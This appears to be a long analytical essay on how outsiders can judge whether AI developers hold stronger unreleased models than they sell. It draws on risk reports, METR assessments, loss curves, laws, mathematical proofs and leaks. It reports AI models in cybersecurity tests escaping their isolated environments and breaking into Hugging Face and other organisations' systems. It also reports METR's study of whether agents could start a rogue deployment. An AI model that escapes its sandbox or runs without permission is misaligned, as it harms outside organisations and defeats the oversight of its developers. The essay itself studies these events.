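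Anthropic's account confirms two of the four claims that people conflate: a stronger model existed, and staff used it routinely. The third claim, that the model is undisclosed, stopped being true when Anthropic wrote about Model 2. The fourth, that Model 2 was stronger in every area, is much less clear.

Anthropic wrote that it did "not currently have plans to release this model externally". It told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains and tests without intending to release them. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor hosted by the OECD, attributes the decision to fears about misalignment and cyberattacks, but Anthropic did not mention these fears in its statement to Axios. Mowshowitz thinks the possible reasons include danger, specialisation and a wish not to speed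 up competitors.

The word "currently" also leaves room for a later release. 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), a Chinese news story, reports that Anthropic had no plan to release Mythos Preview generally either, but was selling Fable 5 two months later.

Anthropic built its main argument about misalignment around Mythos 5 and Model 2, though it also included a short section on other models and a note on its coverage of unreleased models. The company trains many exploratory versions, so these two are a selection. A model that staff used heavily would have been hard to leave out of an honest assessment of internal risk, so Model 2 was probably the strongest model in wide internal use on 15 July. Anthropic could still have had a stronger model in training or in use by a few researchers.

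### One large gap and one small one

Anthropic compared the models on CoBench, its own set of 449 real research and development problems from inside the company, and on its version of the ECI.

| Measure | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoBench | 54.8% | 50.3% | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | 158.9 | 161.3 | 162.8 |

The CoBench scores come from 吕 (2026), *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. 吕 estimates that Model 2 leads Mythos 5 by about 1.5 points on the index, based on limited data and with a wide margin of error. The index scores in the table are less reliable because 新智元 credits them to an online commentator, though their difference of exactly 1.5 points is consistent with 吕's estimate.

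Model 2 scored 12.5 percentage points higher than Mythos 5 on CoBench, which is about 56 more problems solved. If each model had one attempt at each problem, the standard error of the difference is 3.3 points. The 95% range for Model 2's lead is then about 6 to 19 points, so the lead is almost certainly real, though its size is uncertain. Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points below the older Mythos Preview, but that gap could easily be noise. Model 2's lead shrinks to 8 points if it is compared with Mythos Preview instead.

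Model 2's 1.5-point lead over Mythos 5 on the index may not be real. Anthropic hasn't published its exact error range, but Epoch AI's 90% range for Fable 5 extends about three points either way. If Anthropic's scores were equally uncertain and their errors independent, Model 2 could be anywhere from three points behind Mythos 5 to six points ahead. A true lead of 1.5 points would equal a little over a month of progress at the industry's recent rate.

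Specialisation is the most likely reason for the disagreement. If an index is the plain average of sixteen tests, a new model that gains 12 points on two of them and nothing on the rest raises the average by 1.5 points. The ECI uses a statistical fit instead of a plain average, but it dilutes a narrow gain in much the same way. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't bother to give Model 2 a full set of general skills, given its purpose, and 新智元 reports that the model was stronger in some areas and weaker in others. CoBench, by contrast, consists of the work Anthropic wanted done.

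Saturated tests would have the same effect. Anthropic admitted that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered improvements. Such fits typically use an S-shaped curve to relate ability to scores. On that curve, a gain in ability that raises a model's score from 50.3% to 62.8% on one test would raise it from 97% to only about 98% on an easier one. An index built largely from easy tests will therefore distinguish poorly between two strong models. How much this affects Anthropic's index depends on which tests Model 2 took.

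A month or so is a reasonable estimate of how much customers were missing in general. The gap was larger for the work of building AI, but the 12.5 points on CoBench cannot be converted into months, since scores did not rise between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Mowshowitz presumes that Model 2 was several releases ahead for internal purposes, because Anthropic chose to compare its improvement with the very large one from Opus 4.6. That is a stretch, since an improvement smaller than a very large one could still be small.

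The two Chinese reports differ on what a CoBench score of 85% means. 吕 reports Anthropic's estimate that a system that could fully replace its technical staff would score at least 85%, while 新智元 says 85% is the success rate of the company's human researchers. Model 2 scored 22 points below 85%.

### METR's access to four companies

A system card describes a particular model, so a developer can publish system cards for years without mentioning models it hasn't released. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on internal deployment, but that section concerns GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the models OpenAI was releasing.

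METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies instead of models. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. They also shared private information about how staff used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it hard to shut down.

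This kind of access can reveal models that the public doesn't know about. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the public learned of the model on 26 March. Anthropic's most capable internal model was therefore unknown to the public for most of METR's assessment window.

Yet the exercise is weak evidence that any of the four companies held a stronger model than it sold. The term "most capable internal model" sets no minimum level of capability, so if a company has just released its best model, the term refers to that public model.

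Companies could also leave at any point before they approved the use of their private information, and METR would not have disclosed their involvement. Suppose a company with an alarming model would have left 30% of the time and any other company 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio for an alarming model, given that a company stayed, would then be 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, which would lower a 50% suspicion to 44%. xAI's absence from the list is even harder to interpret, because METR may never have asked it to take part, or xAI may have refused, or joined and then left.

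METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved what METR could make public, and could remove or anonymise anything private about itself. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that "interesting pieces of color" were removed without any note. This standard is reasonable for assessing rogue deployments but poor for estimating a capability gap, because an internal model's five-month lead over the company's product might be incidental to METR's conclusions but decisive for an outsider's.

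METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies it assesses. As a result, readers can learn about the four companies as a group but can't tell, for example, whether Google was ahead of OpenAI. Still, the companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

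### The published loss records

OpenAI and Anthropic have since published more continuous records of their models' pretraining loss over time, and both records include models they haven't released.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Give a model the words "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to the next word actually being "chocolate". Do this for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

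loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the correct token at position *i*. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figure for GPT-3.5 was a loss of 0.99, which means the model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of 37%. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, or 40%. OpenAI attributes the first groundbreaking results in mathematics to a model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, and expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

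OpenAI's chart runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and ends with a model labeled only as internal. It shows that the internal model predicts OpenAI's test text better than any model OpenAI has released. Raschka's description of the chart mentions "release or evaluation date", which suggests that the released models are plotted by release date and the internal one by the date it was tested. If so, the last improvement looks faster than it was, because OpenAI could have tested each released model well before releasing it.

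Anthropic published its curve on 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI. On 30 November, Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic and every other frontier developer to follow OpenAI. He also quoted Nathan Calvin, who suspected, without inside information, that the material Anthropic had redacted from METR's November assessment included its loss figures. If Calvin was right, Anthropic withheld the figures in early November for fear of competitive harm, but found that harm acceptable a month later, after its main rival had published.

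Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two records are comparable, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes. An outsider can ask whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than they used to, but can't tell from these records which company's internal model is better.

Even within a single company, loss leaves a great deal open. Kaplan's main objection to using it as a limit is that it misses what reinforcement learning adds, and the figures bear that out:

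| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the revised 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024) | About the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index, about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. So if a company publishes only the loss of an unreleased model, outsiders can tell roughly how good the base model is, but not whether the company has improved it with further training. Anthropic also published index scores for its internal models, which makes its disclosure more useful than OpenAI's for estimating the gap between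 internal and released models, though OpenAI's is better evidence of what may be coming.

Oaoage lists two further weaknesses that Kaplan raises. A company can change its measured loss by altering its training mix or the test format, and a limit on loss might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The first weakness is a reason to treat future loss figures with care, especially once companies have promised to keep loss above a certain level. It is less of a worry for figures from before 2026, which OpenAI had no obvious reason to distort.

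### Disclosure as promotion

Executives sometimes claim to have better models without giving figures. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had better models but lacked the computing capacity to offer them. A year earlier, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Fortune that the models in the company's labs were not that far ahead of what the public could use for free.

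Neither Murati nor Altman named a model, a test or a date. Murati spoke about three months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Her remark may have been accurate about finished models but misleading about research, and we can't tell from her wording. Altman's remark had better support, because OpenAI had announced its Olympiad model the month before. It was also convenient for him, since he was raising very large sums for data centres at the time.

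A remark like Altman's is weak evidence because companies without a finished model always have something promising in training and could say much the same. If a company with a better model would make the claim 80% of the time and a company without one 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.33, and the claim raises a 60% belief that the company has a better model to 67%.

吕 is similarly suspicious about Model 2, and argues that by disclosing a stronger model and stressing its risks, Anthropic signalled to investors that it was still ahead of its competitors. Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public, and investors were asking about competition from cheap Chinese models. Fable 5 accounted for only 11.4% of what American businesses spent on Anthropic's models, according to the payments company Ramp. On the day of the Risk Report, the Chinese developer Zhipu released an open-weight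 model with programming ability close to Fable 5's.

Anthropic's position is that both the report and the model were routine. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company publishes its Risk Report every three to six months. The previous one came out in February, so August was about as late as the schedule allowed, regardless of what the company's bankers were doing. The report's contents would also be odd in an advertisement. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also admitted that its filters against biological weapons had been switched off for eleven months for outside contractors, who exchanged about 133 million messages with its models.

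A skeptic could fairly say that Anthropic has always advertised by warning, but that bears more on why the company spoke than on whether its claim was true. The claim was modest. It was for a slightly better model, with a smaller improvement than the last jump and an index lead within the margin of error. A company making up a model to impress investors would presumably have claimed a larger advance. Misleading investors would also have been a legal risk, because American securities law punishes false statements of material fact, though it is far more forgiving of vague boasts.

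Companies can also have an incentive to understate what their unreleased models can do. Under Anthropic's safety policy, one warning sign is that AI's help has doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic judged in August that AI had sped up its research noticeably, but by less than that. Admitting that it had crossed the line would have been awkward. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anyone who reads the Risk Report only as marketing may miss an understatement.

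### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that covers some unreleased models. Under all three laws, most of the useful information goes to officials, who keep it confidential.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Who receives information about internal models | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The developer's general safety framework |
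| RAISE Act (New York) | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The developer's general safety framework |
| AI Act (European Union) | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office | Summaries, where the code of practice calls for them |

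SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they have given the office.

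The law requires a public report on an individual model only when the developer deploys it, which means making it available to a third party. Halden, the fictional company, could therefore use H4 internally for a year without publishing anything about it. Its quarterly summaries might mention H4, but the law doesn't require names or benchmark scores. The law also exempts the summaries from California's public records law, so a journalist who requested them would get nothing, whether or not H4 existed.

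Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, and those reports are also exempt. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This can happen with a model that nobody outside the company knows about. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a published framework somewhat more weight than a blog post.

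New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in early 2026 to closely follow the Californian law, including its provisions on internal use. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It is uncertain whether both laws will survive. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order can't itself repeal them.

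The European threshold is lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. If the model is intended for the European market, the notice can be due during training, so the Commission may know about the model months before customers do. The voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed but Meta has refused to sign, also commits providers to give the AI Office a detailed safety report by the time they put the model on the market. The Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential.

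Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that never goes on the market. The Act exempts research and development before a market launch. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages at the front, also excludes models used for purely internal processes if these are "not essential for providing a product or a service" and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo's memorandum on internal deployment sets out several readings on which the Act would apply anyway. Model 2 shows why it is hard to decide which models are excluded. If staff use an unreleased model heavily to write the code behind a product sold in Europe, a regulator could argue that the process is essential to the product, and the company could reply that its engineers could do the work without the model.

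In all three places, then, neither the absence of a public filing nor a regulator's silence is evidence that a developer has no stronger model than those it has released.

### Checking a disclosure

The coverage date comes first because it is usually earlier than the publication date and readers tend to overlook it. The Risk Report was published thirty days after its coverage date. In that time a developer gains 1.2 ECI points at the industry's recent rate, or 2.4 at Anthropic's own. Model 2's reported lead was 1.5 points, so the report's account could have been out of date when it appeared. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the coverage date. The curves from December also show an unreleased model dated August, though it could be Model 2 under another label.

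It then matters which models the company had agreed to describe. METR asked for the most capable ones, and OpenAI put a single internal model on its chart without explaining whether it had others. SB 53 uses a threshold of computing operations, but a small model distilled from a large one can fall below such a threshold and still be very good. If a company uses a phrase like "models in wide internal use", an outsider should ask what a model could do without meeting that description. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, proposes three measurements: the share of AI research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power. These would reveal a lot about the company, but a reader could study all three without learning how good its best model is.

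Redactions are easier to judge when someone has described what is missing. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR lists the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. So the redactions probably don't hide a clear answer, but they can still affect a reader's conclusion. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

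The last thing to check is who verified the disclosure and what access they had. Mowshowitz noted in August that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the Risk Report but hadn't. METR then reviewed two sections of it. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the November review, METR also had extensive private data. A reviewer with only the company's report can check whether its argument is coherent but cannot detect a model that the company left out. Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them the same kind of access as its internal risk teams, which would know about any such model.

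## Indirect evidence: results, incidents, leaks and computing power

Outsiders can also learn about unreleased models from evidence that developers did not publish for that purpose. A proof, an accident during testing, a conversation with a reporter or a spending figure can point to a model that no system card covers. Developers have less control over such evidence than over a planned disclosure, but outsiders find it harder to use to estimate how much stronger the unreleased models are than the released ones.

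### Mathematical proofs

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. According to Mills, Alpöge used an unreleased "research" version of Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check at the University of Waterloo in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second, independently written checker found no errors.

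Readers can therefore accept the proof without trusting Anthropic. But a valid Lean proof doesn't show which model found the argument, how many attempts failed or how much computing power the work took, and those facts determine how much the proof reveals about the model.

Alpöge's own contribution was large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account, whose timeline runs from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November. Alpöge had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the matching situation in the full problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is evidence of what the model can do when a specialist chooses its direction, and a customer who only typed in the problem might have got nothing from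 the same model.

Anthropic had already tried something closer to that. In August, it described how an unreleased research version of Claude responded to a request to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Anthropic may have had a better model by November, but by then Claude also had Alpöge's guidance and OpenAI's October result to build on. An outsider who credited the whole difference to a better model would overestimate Anthropic's progress over those three months.

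Using a lot of computing power can also make a model look stronger than it is. Suppose a released model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem in one attempt. If its developer makes 300 independent attempts and uses the proof checker Lean to discard the failures, the chance of at least one proof is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Few customers would pay for 300 attempts, so the proof would look like the work of a stronger model.

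Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem was a case of this kind. A team of agents translated the proof into Lean in a little under two weeks, using about six billion output tokens. Those tokens would have cost $300,000 at the $50 per million that Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5 in June. Yet Anthropic describes the model as general-purpose and "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1", which any customer could use from September. Alpöge has also produced a major result with a public model. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July he used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

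Opinions differ most on how much the Riemann proof reveals about the model's ability outside mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for many years and expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky also has a good answer to an objection that applies to most AI proofs, that developers try many famous problems and announce the ones that turn out to be easy for AI. He points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, over three decades, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. But much valuable work has no definite test, and the measures of AI progress that have accelerated most concentrate on programming and mathematics. The proof is therefore decent evidence of a gap in programming, where a computer can also check the answer, but poor evidence of one in drafting contracts.

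It is also evidence that outsiders had underestimated internal models. Just before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, although Mowshowitz notes that many of them seldom update their forecasts. When a user asked Claude about a 40-day window, it gave a probability of 0.05%. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest mistake was failing to infer from the question that someone might already have a proof.

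### What OpenAI's proofs add

OpenAI's results raise the same questions and allow a better comparison with other people's work. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, reported on 8 September that an unreleased OpenAI model had resolved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI had called this model significantly more capable than Astra, but other people were close behind or ahead on parts of the problem. According to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced 12 hours before OpenAI that he and Alpöge had resolved several closely related problems. They had used a variety of AI models, including OpenAI's. Both teams relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already developed.

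The near-tie suggests that the human strategy had brought the problem within reach of several models, which makes the proof weaker evidence of a large lead. The proof is still some evidence of one, because OpenAI's model settled the main problem when the other team had settled only neighbouring problems. Williams reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's on 20 November, ten weeks later.

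OpenAI published many more proofs in October. Mills credits an unreleased OpenAI model with helping to solve hundreds of problems. Many proofs are stronger evidence than one, since luck and a specialist's years of preparation are unlikely to explain them all. The strength of that evidence still depends on how many problems OpenAI tried. Solving 300 of 500 problems would indicate that the model can handle most research questions it receives, whereas solving 300 of 30,000 would be a 1% success rate, which a public model with a large enough budget might match.

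### Giving public models the same problem

Outsiders can check whether a result came from the model or from the circumstances by giving the same problem to a publicly available model. A rough precedent is the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a geometry conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved. Developments Today's *Another claimed AI math breakthrough arrives fast* relays reports that Anthropic employees soon said Claude Mythos could solve it too. If so, OpenAI's result was no evidence of a lead over Anthropic. But Mythos was not publicly available, and people already knew by then that the conjecture was false, which tells a solver what to look for.

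A fair test would use a public model whose training data ended before anyone published the solution. The model would have no internet access, and it would get the same tools, hints and computing budget as the internal model had. If the public model succeeds, the original result can be explained without a stronger model. A failure is harder to interpret, because one attempt could fail by chance. Even if a public model fails all 20 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

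Most outsiders could not afford a full repeat, since twenty attempts at $300,000 each would cost $6 million. They could instead test the intermediate steps. If Alpöge published the hints he gave and the steps that Claude supplied, an evaluator could give a public model the same hints and count how many of those steps it finds. The count would also be more informative than a single success or failure, because a public model that found 45 of 50 steps would suggest a small gap even if it never completed the proof.

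### The Hugging Face incident

An accident can show that a model exists before its developer is ready to discuss it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Fortune (2026) described Sol as OpenAI's most powerful public model, and OpenAI had released it 12 days earlier.

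OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, calls the stronger model Internal Model 1. OpenAI had begun reinforcement learning on it and several other research models in May and June, and the July test of Internal Model 1 was under way by 8 July, the day before Sol went on sale. OpenAI therefore already had a stronger model than Sol when Sol launched.

The model was first described as "pre-release", which suggested a product on its way to customers. A week later OpenAI said it was an internal research prototype that the company had never intended to release and had since deactivated. Outsiders who had used the first description to predict the next launch had to redo their predictions. In August OpenAI added that the model was "comparable in scale" to Sol. If it was more capable at a similar size, the improvement probably came from training methods,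 so an outsider looking for a larger model would have missed it.

The same investigation produced evidence about Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions another internal model "from the same family as Astra", which misbehaved in a separate test in July. If that was an early version of Astra, OpenAI had it working at least six weeks before general availability. It could also have been a related model that OpenAI never meant to sell. OpenAI said on 28 July that no model planned for upcoming release took part in "exploiting Hugging Face", but this doesn't rule out that the model in the separate test was an early Astra.

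None of this measures the gap between Internal Model 1 and Sol. OpenAI gave no comparative scores in its announcement, and the test conditions were very different from those under which customers used Sol. OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards, and the agents that did most of the damage used an exceptional amount of computing power and shared discoveries with one another. Mills attributes the break-in to unreleased models, and Internal Model 1 did drive most of it, but OpenAI found that Sol agents had repeated part of the attack and copied some private data. Sol, which was already on general sale with filters, therefore had some of the ability that alarmed people.

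### Anthropic's review

Anthropic responded by searching its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and reports that models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were Opus 4.7, which customers could use; Mythos 5, which was available only to approved partners; and an unnamed "internal research test model". Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) adds that Anthropic did not intend the internal model for general release.

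Anthropic published the review on 30 July, two weeks before its Risk Report disclosed the stronger Model 2. The review's unnamed model may have been Model 2, since both were unreleased research models with no planned launch, but Anthropic didn't say so, and Model 1 also fits that description. Anthropic called the unnamed model its "latest", a weaker claim than OpenAI's "even more capable", because a laboratory's latest experiment can easily be worse than its best model. An outsider reading the review on 30 July should have become nearly certain that Anthropic had an unreleased model, but only somewhat more confident that it had a stronger one.

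The incidents don't help rank the three models either. Each model faced a different exercise, and Anthropic warns against treating the cases as a controlled comparison. It also says the attacks used only basic techniques.

Accidents are valuable evidence partly because a developer can't always choose when to reveal them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Anthropic had more choice, because the two affected organisations it had contacted had not noticed anything. But most models never cause an accident that outsiders hear about. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After finding a fourth incident, Anthropic scanned some 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. A developer with no reported incidents could have a much stronger model that behaved well, that it tested in a better-sealed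 environment, or that it had not tested in this way.

### Q* and o1

Leaks can be checked once the product appears. The best-known leak concerned OpenAI's Q*. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman, Reuters reported that staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters also reported that some people at OpenAI believed Q* might be a breakthrough towards AI that outperforms humans at most valuable work, and that, with a great deal of computing power, it could solve maths problems at the level of primary-school pupils. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the claims. The Verge then quoted a source who said the board had never received such a letter.

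The reports were right that the project existed and was important. In July 2024 Reuters linked Q* to a reasoning project code-named Strawberry, and in September OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. Within two years, developers across the industry were training reasoning models.

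The reports were a poor guide to how far ahead OpenAI was when they appeared. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on a standard set of primary-school word problems in March 2023, so the leaked result was no better than what the public could get. An outsider who inferred in November 2023 that OpenAI had a working model far beyond GPT-4 would have been wrong. But it would also have been a mistake to dismiss the leak because the mathematics was easy, since the method kept improving as OpenAI gave it more computing power and became the most important advance of the following year.

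The more dramatic claims held up less well. OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk and sold it to the public. Helen Toner, who was on the board that dismissed Altman, later attributed the decision to a loss of trust in him and did not mention a discovery. People who leak research often know what excited their colleagues but may be guessing about how it relates to the board's decisions.

Leaked documents can be more specific than this, as the draft that Anthropic accidentally exposed in March 2026 was.

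### The Axios report of November 2026

Mills's report concerns models that already exist, so it is more relevant to the present gap than the Q* leak was in 2023. More than two dozen sources told Axios that internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI had become so powerful that many employees no longer thought the companies could release them safely. The sources described a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and even whether to train new ones. Opinions differed on whether the problems of control could be fixed.

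The number of sources matters less than how independent they are. Suppose each source would be 1.5 times as likely to call the internal models far more powerful if that were true than if it were false. If 24 sources had formed their views separately, the combined likelihood ratio would be 1.5²⁴, or about 17,000. If all 24 were repeating the impression left by one internal demonstration, the ratio would be 1.5. The actual ratio is presumably somewhere in between, since colleagues talk to one another but also use the models in their own work.

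Mills describes the sources as familiar with the internal debates, and some of those who spoke about the debates work outside the two companies. A person can be familiar with a debate without having used the model. Employees who have used it can give the internal and public models the same task on the same day, which no outsider can do. But an Anthropic employee can normally do this only for Anthropic's models, so two dozen sources could include only a handful who can compare the models at either company. Internal versions may also seem stronger only because they have fewer filters and larger computing budgets.

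The sources had some reasons to exaggerate. Several told Axios they feared executives would put profit before safety, and someone who wants a company to slow down has an incentive to describe its models as alarming. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to contact a reporter. But employees who own shares have a financial reason not to suggest that their company's best products may be unsellable, and any employee who speaks risks their job. These pressures probably distort the claims about danger more than the claim that stronger models exist.

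Neither company denies that claim in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which suggests that it has such a model.

Mills's report cites the Riemann proof, OpenAI's mathematical results and the Hugging Face break-in as public signs of the models' power. An outsider who has already raised an estimate because of those events should not raise it again because Axios mentions them. The new evidence is the sources' own comparison, in which "far more powerful" could mean five points on the ECI or twenty. Curves that Anthropic published ten days later showed that the report was right about the direction for Anthropic. Loss figures gave OpenAI's claim less direct support.

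### How much computing goes to unreleased work

A developer's spending on computing limits what it could have trained. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' research and development budgets with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models. These budgets exclude the computing used to answer customers' requests.

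| Developer | Period | Research and development computing | Share for final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing therefore went to something other than the models it released. This remainder covers small-scale experiments, generating training data and basic research, as well as models that the companies never released. The estimates do not separate these uses, so they do not show how much went to secret models. Denain and Wu think all three companies probably either released their largest models of 2025 or made their non-public commercial models by giving the same base models a little extra training.

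The figures are also rough. Epoch AI based the OpenAI estimate on press reports of documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of that year. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive model in the calculation, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges put the cost anywhere from about $130 million to $1.2 billion. Leaving out MiniMax's video models lowers its share from 22.6% to about 12%. The companies' experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the shares would be different if measured in calculations rather than dollars.

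The GPT-4.5 estimate also implies a lag of about five months between the end of training and release. Epoch AI thinks training probably ran from May to September 2024, and OpenAI released the model in February 2025.

A developer's budget can rule out a hidden model if the developer could not have afforded to train one, but the largest companies now spend too much for this test to work. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. One per cent of that would pay for all the final training runs behind Epoch's 2024 estimate. A stronger model also need not cost more to train, as Internal Model 1's similarity in scale to Sol suggests. High spending shows that a developer could afford a held-back model, but there was already little doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic could.

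### The longest useful training run

Some people worry more about a company or state secretly training one enormous model for many years than about a lead of a few months. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) gives an economic reason to doubt that such a model would be any good. Hardware and training methods keep improving, but a developer that starts a long run today commits itself to today's chips and methods. A rival can start later with better ones and still finish first.

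Suppose the developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date *T* and has a fixed budget. Hardware and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, and the developer can't change them once the run starts. A run of length *L* must start at *T* − *L*, when each dollar buys computing in proportion to exp(*g*(*T* − *L*)). The run then uses that computing for *L* years, so its total yield is

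yield = *L* × exp(*g*(*T* − *L*))

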